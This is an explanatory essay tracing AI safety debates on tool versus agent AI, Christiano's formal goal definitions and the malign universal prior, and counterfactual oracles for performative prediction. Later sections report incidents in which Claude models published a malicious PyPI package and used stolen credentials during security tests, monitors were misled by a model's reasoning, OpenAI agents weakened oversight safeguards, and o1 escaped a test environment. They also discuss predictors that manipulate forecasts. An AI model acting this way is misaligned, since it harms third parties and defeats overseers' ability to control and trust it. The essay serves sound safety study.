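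The planning problem and the disease example assume a program that searches through many options and picks the one with the best predicted result. A pretrained language model doesn't do this when it answers, and its pretraining didn't score continuations by what a reader would do next. Reinforcement learning from human feedback brings back a milder form of the problem, because it favours answers for their effect on the people who rate them. The protein example doesn't depend on search, because a person who can't check an answer has to take it on trust however the machine arrived at it.

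Yudkowsky also doubted that there was a single predictive algorithm for neuroscientists to find. He argued that people can't solve a Rubik's Cube in 20 moves with their inborn planning ability. They learned how by studying the mathematics for decades and writing programs that work differently from a brain, and a machine meant to outdo humanity would have to do such research too. Karnofsky turned out to be right that one general method could yield predictions in almost every field, since pretraining uses the same simple formula for chemistry as for football, but Yudkowsky was right that this wouldn't be enough for the hardest problems. Developers now also train language models to reason at length, and agents built on them write and run their own programs.

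Yudkowsky also argued that tool AI was not an obvious solution, so the institute had not been negligent in failing to discuss it. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had all thought about advanced AI without settling on tool AI. The leading AI textbook had three and a half pages on Friendly AI and the risks of AI and did not mention it. He rejected the claim that most software advises people. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people think of software as something that makes suggestions because the suggestions are the part they see.

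In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his idea more precise by asking whether AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, could be turned into a safe tool. AIXI predicts the next piece of sensory data by combining the predictions of an enormous range of possible programs. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would know what these programs were representing. One might describe the world as atoms and another as something no human had thought of, and an observer could read off only whether the next input would be a 1 or a 0. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software also represents things in unfamiliar ways, yet programmers still build usable displays for it. Yudkowsky pointed out that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 different algorithms, and that it would be hard to say why it made any particular prediction.

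A language model's internal workings are as opaque as Yudkowsky expected. But because it is trained to predict human language, it can state its conclusions in ordinary words without a separately designed `report` function. Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky anticipated this. Users can read the model's explanation, but it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

### The argument that tools become agents

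Tallinn had raised another difficulty in 2011, which proved more durable than those about planning. Somebody could connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the data to send to the internet to reach some measurable goal, such as minimising the oxygen in the atmosphere (Tallinn's example), and then sends that data. The predictor doesn't need to change, or to have any preference about oxygen. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably possible, but doubted that people would do it carelessly. Connecting Google Maps to the controls of a car, he wrote, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He expected people to let software act only once they were very confident it was safe.

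*Tools want to become agents*, a short post that grew out of a conversation with the researcher Daniel Dewey, describes how a tool's advice could lead its owner to make it an agent. The best plan for reaching a goal uses the owner's resources well. One of these resources is the AI itself, which may do many jobs better than anything else the owner has. A tool that honestly reports the best plan may therefore recommend that the owner put it in charge.

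Bostrom had a different worry in *Superintelligence*. A program that has to solve very hard problems may need to plan its own search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. If the program were capable enough, its search might produce a plan to acquire more computers and get rid of anyone who could interrupt it. If the software carried out that plan, it could cause a catastrophe even though nobody had set out to build an agent. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build an agent deliberately, since programmers could then see more easily which criteria would determine its behaviour.

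The fullest statement of the case came in 2016 from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of the argument is economic. If a person has to approve each step, that person soon becomes the slowest part of the process. By a rule known as Amdahl's law,

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

where h is the share of the original time that the person takes and k is how many times faster the machine's share becomes. In Gwern's example of automated trading, the person accounts for half the delay. A machine ten times as fast then makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, and no machine, however quick, could more than double its speed. A competitor who removes the person has no such limit. People may also stop adding anything useful. In tournaments where humans and chess programs played as teams, the human partners at first chose most of the moves, but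 by about 2007 games increasingly turned on human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Gwern also disputed that Google Maps is a pure tool. Google presumably tests variations on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, drivers act on the suggested routes, and the system receives data about the resulting traffic. YouTube went further by replacing its system for predicting the next video a person would watch. The new system used reinforcement learning to account for later effects. The lead researcher called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state".

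In the rest of the essay, Gwern argues that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can restrict itself to answering questions, and sometimes acting helps it learn. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a material cracks, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Choosing test temperatures at random takes on the order of a thousand tests. If the engineer always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, about ten are enough, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A system that chooses its own data can similarly learn from much less of it. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players. It reached professional strength by predicting human moves, but became superhuman only after playing against itself.

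The claim that an agent can always match a tool is true only if the agent has enough data to learn when it should refrain from acting. The claim also doesn't specify how large the agent's advantage is, and evidence from language models suggests that it varies a great deal. Most of their general knowledge comes from predicting a fixed collection of text, which the network does not choose. Reinforcement learning then improves them considerably on tasks with checkable answers. A critic of Gwern made this point on LessWrong when GPT-3.5 was current, arguing that large static predictors would provide most of the capability even in systems that act, and that tools and agents would specialise more than they would compete. Gwern answered that these predictors had learned from text written by agents, so they could already produce plans and imitate people pursuing goals. In a note added to the essay,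 Gwern wrote that Bostrom's worry about planning inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 showed how well a pure predictor could imitate an agent.

### Language models run as agents

The harness that turns a language model into an agent does much the same job as Tallinn's master program. According to Gwern, somebody connected OpenAI's model to a command line within weeks of the company opening access to it in June 2020.

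Companies now do this on a large scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone.

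These figures support Gwern's economic argument better than Karnofsky's expectation of restraint. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day. In a survey about hypothetical trade-offs, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep them. Researchers still decide what to delegate, though, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's statement that "humans are still central to AI development". The survey doesn't test the other half of Gwern's argument, that acting makes a system more intelligent. That would require comparing similar models trained with and without the chance to act.

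Karnofsky had assumed that people would become very confident in a system before they let it act. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

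In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a package containing harmful code on PyPI, an online library that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model sought money and access only because they were useful for its task, which resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

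The incidents show how much harm can follow when a model pursues an ordinary assigned goal too single-mindedly. They do not show a tool turning into an agent on its own, because Anthropic had already placed the models in harnesses, assigned them cyberattacks and switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. Some of the models tried to stop, and the internal research model in one incident did stop once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic called the faults recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify continuing. When Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

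They also bear on Karnofsky's hope that people could inspect a machine's reasoning without being misled. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later tested automated monitors, designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, on this written reasoning. They missed the case because they classified it as harmless on the basis of that reasoning. Anthropic admitted that it had also relied too heavily at first on the model's stated beliefs. It found weak evidence in the network's internal activity that some of these statements were more confident than the model's internal state. EconoTimes reports a related problem at OpenAI, where two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

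Most participants later returned to the debate. Nearly ten years after Karnofsky's post, Gwern thought the rebuttal still basically stood, and cited military drones, for which earlier promises of constant human control had eroded. By then Gwern had also come to think that agency is hard to keep out of a capable system, whereas the earlier debate had treated it as something engineers would have to add. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective, and that companies encourage this because their customers want it. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. Karnofsky also moved away from his 2012 position.

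## Predicting one person: Christiano's definitions of 2011 and 2012

Karnofsky's pseudocode assumed a function that would turn a user's request into a scoring rule. Christiano attempted a harder version of this task, writing a complete goal for a powerful AI in mathematics. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) said the result did not adequately solve the problem of controlling AI. But as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

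"Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is good, in place of a description of what is good. Christiano put the idea in one line in a later essay, *Indirect decision theory*:

U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The 2012 post tried to define the "I" and the "process of reflection" exactly.

### From a record to a goal

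The definition has four steps.

1. Researchers record one person's inputs and outputs in great detail, including brain scans.
2. A mathematical rule picks out the simplest programs that reproduce the record. These programs define H, a model of the person that can also respond to situations the person never met.
3. H gets access to T, an imagined computer with unlimited time and memory, and thinks for as long as it likes.
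4. H eventually outputs a number, U, and the AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

Christiano discussed the details with readers on LessWrong under the title *Formalizing value extrapolation*. T could be an ordinary programming language, such as Python, running with unlimited memory. He expected the person to use it first to build a pleasant place to work and then to create colleagues. These might be copies of the person, models of other people, or the inhabitants of simulated worlds like Earth. Together they would work out what the AI should do. Christiano proposed this elaborate set-up because he thought people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on survival and leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

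An AI can have a reason to try to raise the number, even though a definition has already fixed it, because the number can depend on how the AI behaves. With an unlimited computer, the imagined researchers could simulate the AI and see what it does. If they would output 0.9 when it cures diseases and leaves people in charge, and 0 when it seizes power, an AI that works this out has a reason to cure diseases. One commenter compared this to a trade, in which the AI has power over our world but cares only about the number, while the imagined researchers control the number and care about our world.

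No physical computer could carry out the four steps, but the AI would only have to reason about their likely result, much as someone can tell that a friend will dislike a film without simulating the friend's brain.

Christiano's predictor covered one person's behaviour, and its only purpose was to define a goal for a separate agent, which would supply the intelligence and take the actions. Language models are built so that people can use the predicted text directly, but nobody would ask Christiano's predictor questions or have it write anything.

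### The universal prior

The second step needs an exact meaning for "simplest". Christiano used the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. As Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains, it is meant to give a probability for any string of symbols, whatever the string describes. It does so by considering every possible computer program and giving each one a weight that depends only on its length:

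weight of p = 2^(−length of p in bits)

A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. To make a prediction, one discards every program that contradicts the record, groups the rest by what they predict next, and adds up the weights in each group.

Suppose only two programs fit the record of a person. The first is a model of the person and is 1,000 bits long. The second is the same model with an added instruction to answer "no" to every question after the record ends, which makes it 1,010 bits long. Because the first is 10 bits shorter, it gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the second. The predictor therefore assigns a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%, to the person continuing to behave normally. A realistic model of a person would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the ratio.

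Nobody can calculate the universal prior exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce an output. Christiano could still use it in a definition, since he wasn't proposing to build the predictor.

### Doubts about the person and the AI

Readers on LessWrong doubted that one person could do the job. Someone alone with unlimited computing power might procrastinate forever among simulated pleasures, or gradually become a different sort of person while setting up a society of copies. The imagined researchers might also decide that their own interests matter more than those of people outside, and reward the AI for serving them. Even a typing mistake could be fatal, because a calculation that never finished would leave the AI with no number to aim at. Christiano suggested stopping any calculation after, say, a million years, but admitted that this safeguard couldn't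 be permanent, since the person would eventually need to run calculations of any length.

Another reader worried that, before the AI had worked out what the researchers would want, it would have the usual reasons to gather resources but would not yet know which side effects were unacceptable. Christiano thought it would know enough. People can guess that U would be low in a world where the AI tortures humans, so an AI that reasons as well as people could guess this too.

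A commenter tested that claim with a thought experiment. It replaced the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but from which nobody can feasibly recover it, and added an instruction to search through all possible data until some matched the code. The new definition would pick out the same person and the same U. People would still know that torture scores badly, but the AI could no longer learn this by studying the definition. Christiano replied that the AI could learn it from people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The commenter wondered what the AI would ask, since nobody had formalised "torture".

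I think the objection would be stronger against a machine given only its own definition than against one trained on a large body of human text.

### The simplest program may not contain the person

Four months before the April post, *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) described several ways a definition based on simplicity could pick out the wrong thing. The most basic is that the shortest program that reproduces the record might describe the whole universe.

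Suppose, using invented numbers, that the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe take 1,000 bits to describe, and that locating the record in the universe takes another 500, for a total of 1,500. A model of the person alone has to include the person's memories and habits, which might take many millions of bits. The description of the universe then gets almost all the weight. It reproduces the record perfectly, but it doesn't provide a separate model of the person that can be connected to an imagined computer. The definition depends on what the person would do in a situation that never occurred, and a program that replays history doesn't determine that.

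A second hazard arises if somebody with far more computing power is simulating the person. The simulator could predict what the recording would show, or interfere with it, without the person noticing. Another hazard arises if the agent being defined can reason about those who study it. If it realises that they are using its behaviour as a specification, it can change its behaviour to influence what they build. Christiano thought a different measure of simplicity might deal with some of these hazards, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

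### Agents inside the predictor

In 2016 Christiano extended the worry about simulators into an argument that the universal prior is "malign". Some very short programs describe large universes with simple laws, and intelligent civilisations might evolve in some of them. Such a civilisation could discover that its universe is simple and infer that it carries a lot of weight in the universal prior. If people elsewhere used the prior to make important decisions, the civilisation could try to influence those decisions by writing out the data those people were likely to have seen, in a place where a short program would read it. The program would predict the data correctly for a while, and so keep its weight, until the civilisation wrote something false at a decisive moment.

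The argument depends on this kind of program being shorter than an honest one. An honest program has to describe a universe and then single out one particular record in it. Suppose that singling out the record takes 300 bits, and that the manipulators' program needs only 60 bits for the instruction to read off the data. A one in a thousand chance that the civilisation would try this at all adds about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. Dividing its efforts among a billion important decisions adds about 30. The total is 100 bits, so if the two universes are equally simple, the manipulators' program gets 2²⁰⁰ times the weight of the honest one. These numbers are invented, and the argument fails if the real ones favour the honest program. The manipulators have an advantage because they can aim only at records that matter, while the honest program has to find its record among countless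 unimportant ones.

Christiano's 2012 definition would be an attractive target for manipulation, because whoever controls the prediction of H controls the AI's goal. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a similar case, in which people use an ideal predictor to find out what someone will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room.

One objection is that the inhabitants of a universe can't observe which part of it a program outputs, so they wouldn't know where to write. Christiano answers that they could write in many likely places at once, and that a short program would only need to be more likely to read those places than to read an ordinary camera or hard drive.

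The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. A civilisation inside a computer program could influence a predictor that really uses the universal prior, but it can't simulate that predictor, because the prior is uncomputable. It could simulate predictors that use a practical approximation, but practical methods have to favour programs that run quickly. The civilisation's program is simple, but it has to simulate a universe for billions of years before it predicts anything, so it would be too slow to influence those predictors.

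In the discussion that followed, one commenter answered that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. An expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess which signals officials will trust without simulating the government. Nostalgebraist replied that an approximation can behave quite differently from the ideal, even when the error looks small. For example, when air flows over a wing, friction matters only in a thin layer next to the surface, but a calculation that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. The two agreed that their main disagreement was whether an approximation would be good enough in the case of the universal prior.

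Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, describes a third reason for doubt. If an ideal reasoner concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose owners intend to interfere, perhaps people should believe this too, and the prior is not wrong. Wyeth had held this view and came to doubt it somewhat. Even if the view is right, a definition of a person based on the prior would still yield whatever the simulators chose.

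### From ideal predictors to neural networks

Most of this argument doesn't apply to a trained neural network. Developers train one network rather than searching through all possible programs and weighting them by length. That network does a limited amount of calculation for each token, far too little to simulate a universe. Nostalgebraist's point about speed is therefore much stronger here than against the ideal predictor.

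A more modest version of the worry doesn't involve other universes. A commenter who defended Christiano's argument pointed out that if a prediction method made the best use of its computing power, no agent inside it could predict better. Real training methods fall short of that, so training might produce an internal process that pursues a goal because doing so happens to improve its predictions. For Christiano's worry to apply, that process would have to predict the training data at least as well as the alternatives, with the same limited computation. It would also need a goal beyond prediction, a way to recognise when a false prediction would serve that goal, and enough stability to survive further training.

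The pretraining formula doesn't rule this out. The safety argument for Scientist AI depends on dangerous predictors being rare, but Christiano describes a way of weighting predictors under which dangerous ones might dominate. Another participant in the discussion thought the malign prior was irrelevant to real AI, because a system built from a language model could recognise this sort of manipulation and disregard it, as people can. That seems plausible for manipulation by imagined civilisations, but it doesn't help if the goal-directed process is part of the network.

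### A definition that nobody could test

Some researchers still pursue mathematically defined goals, including Leake and Persson, who worked on one at a group called Orthogonal in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. Christiano kept the idea of long reflection but changed how an AI would use it. In *Safe AI from question-answering*, the AI makes each decision by asking what its user would choose after considering the situation at great length. This resembles his later proposal for agents guided by predicted approval.

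He proved that, under certain assumptions, no other AI could get better results by the user's standards unless it was also better at answering such questions. Suppose that the user would rate one AI's results at 0.6 and another's at 0.9, and that each AI makes three decisions. If the first AI's choices are replaced with the second's, one decision at a time, the rating rises by a total of 0.3, or an average of 0.1 per decision. The second AI is therefore, on average, ten percentage points more likely to give the user's considered answer.

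The proof assumes that the user's reflection would go well, which Christiano acknowledged nobody could check. The reflection would never take place, so it could not provide training examples. The imagined user would also be in a situation completely unlike ordinary life, and might conclude that it was a simulation and behave erratically. Christiano expected that a failure would most likely be harmless because the system would simply not work. But he saw these problems as a reason to look for designs in which developers could train an AI on the same kind of task they wanted it to perform.

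## Counterfactual oracles: predicting as if nobody will read the answer

A program can score each forecast against what later happens, so forecasting seems like the easiest task to train an AI on directly. But people act on forecasts, so a forecast can change the event it describes, a problem already noted in the 2012 oracle paper.

Economists had worried about this for much longer. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing one can make it false. Machine-learning researchers now call such forecasts performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that also performs an act, such as making a promise. Perdomo and colleagues applied the term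 to predictive models in 2020.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. In a simpler version with invented numbers, the probability of a run is 0.1 if nobody sees a forecast. If depositors read a forecast of x, some of them withdraw their money, and the probability becomes

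p(x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

A forecast of 0.3 leads to a run with probability 0.34, so it is too low, while a forecast of 0.7 leads to a run with probability 0.66, so it is too high. Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the probability it produces, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Suppose the developers penalise the oracle by its squared error, (outcome − x)², where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that honesty gets the best expected score as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. Once depositors read the forecast, the expected penalty is

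p(x)(1 − x)² + (1 − p(x))x² = 0.1 + 0.6x(1 − x)

The only accurate forecast, 0.5, has the highest expected penalty, 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have a penalty of only 0.1. An oracle that chose its answers to minimize this penalty would therefore announce that a run was either impossible or certain, and announcing that it was certain would raise the real probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

Squared error shares this problem with other proper scoring rules, which give better expected scores when the outcome is less uncertain. A forecaster that can influence the outcome therefore gains by making it more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats the observation that dead people are much more predictable than living ones. A self-consistent forecast can still do harm: the forecast of 0.5 is perfectly accurate, but it makes a run five times as likely as if the newspaper had printed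 nothing.

### Scoring only the unread answers

Armstrong's remedy was to score the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. In a short post dated 12 February, *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, Armstrong (2015) suggested choosing a random event that the AI can't manipulate, such as the recorded but unrevealed result of a past process. That event would determine whether the oracle's output was erased before anyone read it. On 3 June 2015, *An Oracle standard trick* recommended this as a default precaution for every oracle whose design allowed it.

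Armstrong followed with the mathematics in March 2016, in *True answers from AI*. On 20 July 2016 he posted a draft paper under the heading *Three Oracle designs*. In the draft, the machine was called the "Counterfactually Unread Agent", with an acknowledgment that the designs could do with better names. Armstrong and O'Rorke published the finished paper in November 2017 and called the machine the counterfactual oracle. Later researchers generally cite the 2017 paper, but the idea was public more than two years earlier.

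The oracle puts its forecast into a sealed system. A random process then erases the forecast with a small probability, say one time in a hundred. When this happens, nobody ever learns what the forecast was. The developers wait to see whether the bank suffers a run, and a program calculates the oracle's score. The other 99 times, people read the forecast and the oracle gets nothing, whatever the bank's fate. In symbols,

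reward = E × (2qu − q²)

where E is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't, q is the oracle's forecast, and u is the outcome. If Q is the probability of a run after an erasure, the expected reward is

P(E) × (2qQ − q²)

This is highest when q = Q. In the bank example Q is 0.1, so the bracket equals 0.01 for an honest forecast of 0.1, −0.15 for a forecast of 0.5, and −0.8 for a forecast of 1. The probability of erasure multiplies all three values equally, so the honest forecast still scores highest. The oracle gains nothing by frightening depositors, because it earns points only when no depositor has seen its answer.

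Several readers of the June 2015 post thought the scheme required the oracle to hold a false belief, which might spoil its reasoning about other things. Armstrong replied that it didn't, because the oracle can know that people will probably read its message. Its utility function counts only the cases in which they don't, so it acts as though they never would.

The formula removes the incentive to manipulate people through the message, but not through any other channel. In the comments on the 2016 post, Armstrong worked out that an oracle with another way to affect the outcome would still forecast honestly. Its expected reward would be proportional to Q², so it could increase that reward by making a run more likely. Under ordinary squared error, it would gain by making the outcome more certain in either direction. Armstrong therefore assumed that the oracle was boxed, meaning the message was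 its only output.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Some answers can be scored only after somebody has read and tried them, which is impossible if the answer is erased. For such questions, the 2017 paper proposed a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people have approved in advance. For example, a chemist with 32 candidate compounds could ask which one binds best to a protein. The reply carries only five bits of information (2⁵ = 32), which leaves very little room for persuasion, and the chemist can score it by testing the compound.

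The list has to stay short, so users are tempted to split up a longer answer. With 1,024 compounds, the chemist might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If the chemist couldn't check anything until both halves arrived, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message and both could benefit from the result. The design therefore suits problems that people can divide into small questions whose answers they can check one at a time. Both designs also need tasks to be episodic, meaning that an oracle's reward for one question doesn't depend on what happens in later ones.

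### The human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano had already been using a similar device, and in a comment on Armstrong's February 2015 post he linked to several places where he had used it. He mainly used it for supervision, where he wanted to predict a person's judgement.

In Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an autonomous system buys assets or operates heavy machinery. Whenever it needs human feedback, it has a small chance, say 0.001%, of consulting a person, who gets the relevant context and can take hours to respond. Whether or not it does, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction immediately.

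A system that makes ten million decisions a day would consult people on 100 of them. If each consultation took an hour, thirteen people working eight-hour days could do the work. Christiano thought consulting people this rarely could make human oversight better as well as cheaper, since a person who spends an hour on one decision makes fewer mistakes than a person who has to approve one every few seconds. A committee or, in principle, an electorate could be consulted instead of one person.

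This kind of prediction only has to match what a person would say, whereas forecasting a bank run can require more than human ability. Christiano therefore argued that good enough predictors would certainly exist by the time machines reached broadly human-level intelligence. He also thought a capable system would need few direct examples. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weaker system would need to consult people more often, though many similar machines could share the results.

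Christiano wanted some consultations to actually take place, to supply training data and to keep the people involved from forgetting how to do the job. The prediction is therefore about an experiment that is sometimes carried out, unlike the imagined reflection in his 2012 definition.

If the predictor is good, any failure of the system is either a prediction error or a mistake the person would have made too. But Christiano acknowledged that the arrangement does little to stop a system that tries to escape supervision. Such a system would have many ways to bypass people even in an ordinary human-in-the-loop setup, and the predictor adds one more part that can fail.

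### What erasure leaves out

In the bank example, the counterfactual oracle gives a run a probability of 0.1. Depositors read this forecast on 99 occasions out of 100, and the probability then rises to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The forecast is correct only if nobody sees it. Readers can't easily correct it, because the oracle's scores carry no information about how readers respond. Publishing 0.18 instead would raise the probability to 0.244.

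The error is small when few people act on the answer, and it disappears for questions such as when an earthquake will strike. It grows as people depend more on the oracle. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out in 2015 that if companies and traders normally relied on its predictions, an erasure would suddenly take away their best source of information. The oracle would then be forecasting how the market behaves during that disruption. The same reader suggested a military version, in which the oracle describes what an enemy would do if it discovered that a country's defences had lost their guidance.

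Erasures have to be rare because nobody can use an erased answer, but Christiano warned in February 2015 against making them too rare. If an event has a one-in-a-million probability, a reasoner that assumes it has happened may find strange explanations more likely than ordinary ones, such as that the set-up is a simulation. People also behave oddly when something almost impossible happens. They might panic and switch the machine off, and the oracle's answers would then depend on how they panic. If one answer in a hundred is erased, erasures are routine and people can still read the other 99%.

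The erasure also has to be complete. If a copy of the answer survives in a log file and an engineer later reads it, the answer has a reader on an occasion when it was supposed to have none. Other groups' oracles cause a similar problem. A commenter on a later post pointed out that if several groups each built a counterfactual oracle for the stock market and erased answers at different times, traders would still read the other oracles' forecasts whenever one oracle's answer was erased. Each oracle would then learn from a market that the others were influencing. The commenter suggested that all the groups use the same source of random numbers, so that every oracle's answer was erased at the same time.

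### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

The scheme closely resembles ordinary machine learning, because what Armstrong called erasure turns the current question into a training example. A commenter on *True answers from AI* restated the scheme in 2016 as advice to hide the learner's output whenever one gathers training data. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano described his own version as labelling a random subset of the cases a system meets in use and training on them continuously. Dai (2019) stated the equivalence in a title, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*.

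Dai lists the features that matter. A program compares the oracle's output with a label that people or other systems produce without seeing that output. Training never stops, so the oracle can adapt as the world changes. After the oracle has answered, the system picks at random which cases to use for training. If the oracle can't predict the choice, it can't behave well on training cases and differently on the rest.

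Christiano calls this a formal guarantee, and it is an advantage over training on old data and hoping that new cases will be similar. But like any random sample, it can miss rare events. If one decision in a million is disastrous, a system that makes ten million decisions a day causes ten disasters daily, and a 0.001% sample would include one of them about every 27 years.

The translation also reveals problems that were hard to see when these systems were described as oracles. Dai objected to the 2017 paper's description of its designs as safe. Training might produce a network that pursues something other than a low penalty on the current question. An oracle might expect a hostile government or another AI to take control of its training signal, and shape its answers to suit that future controller. An imperfect prediction of a person might in effect model someone with different values. Dai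 also lists Christiano's earlier objection to the universal prior, which concerned simulators.

The researcher Alex Turner objected that the program calculating the penalty runs on a physical computer, and a sufficiently capable oracle might look for ways to tamper with it. Dai thought this risk was much smaller than when people read the answers before scoring them, but came to see it as more than a computer security problem. Developers would want a network that tries to match the label while ignoring any power it has to change the label, and Dai thought this was a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

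### When a trained predictor gains from influence

Armstrong's argument concerns an oracle that already chooses its answers for their expected score. Research on performative prediction has partly answered the separate question of whether ordinary training produces such an oracle.

In one of the two procedures Oesterheld and colleagues compared, the forecaster picks the answer with the best expected score, taking its own influence into account. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the chosen forecast almost never matches the probabilities that result from it, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. In 948 random simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast missed the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10. With only two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but the stakes then have to vary enormously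 from one probability to another. No scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small with three or more outcomes.

The other procedure is closer to how developers train neural networks. They collect data, adjust the model to fit it, publish new forecasts and collect data again. Each adjustment treats the data as given, so the model is not rewarded for having changed the world. In the bank example, a model that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.18, then 0.244, then about 0.295, and approaches 0.5 rather than 0 or 1.

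Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer, since the forecasts end up honest and the procedure doesn't select a result for any purpose. It can still do damage: five rounds of retraining would more than triple the probability of a run, even though the developers didn't intend this and the model wasn't optimizing for it. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own version of the example, the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated retraining settles at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above, so the bank's survival may depend on the model's first forecast.

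A model could nevertheless come to exploit its influence, and Hudson describes four ways this might happen:

- The model might search over possible forecasts and compare their expected scores, because somebody built it that way or because it learned to.
- Developers or markets might keep whichever models score best in use.
- A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once it knows that people will read its forecasts.
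- Developers might replace gradient-based training with some other method.

The discussion under Dai's post contains an example of the second. Suppose a training program scrambles a model's parameters whenever it fails a task, and leaves them unchanged otherwise. Each update depends on only one task, but the models that last are those whose behaviour makes future tasks easy. Another participant replied that most commonly used algorithms don't work like this, and converge, at least roughly, on good performance within a single episode. This supports the view that standard training does little to encourage a predictor to manipulate anyone. The rule against selecting models by results, which the Scientist AI design later adopted, rules out the kind of selection in the example.

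Pretraining avoids the problem because its documents already exist when the model predicts them. Hudson's third route is still possible for a language model, though, because nothing in pretraining shows how the model will treat a question whose answer depends on its reply.

Some researchers propose asking for conditional forecasts instead of hiding the answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No forecast is correct, because a high one triggers distancing and a low one lets the outbreak happen. Two conditional forecasts, one of few cases with distancing and one of many cases without it, solve the problem because both remain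 true whatever the government reads. They are also more useful to the government than a counterfactual oracle's single number.

Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to misreport, because the forecaster can now influence which action people choose. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one action has a 50% chance of producing the desired outcome and another has a 25% chance. Under logarithmic scoring, the rule used in pretraining, if the forecaster reports honestly, people choose the better action and its expected penalty is 0.69. If it falsely reports 20% for that action, people choose the other, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected penalty falls to 0.56.

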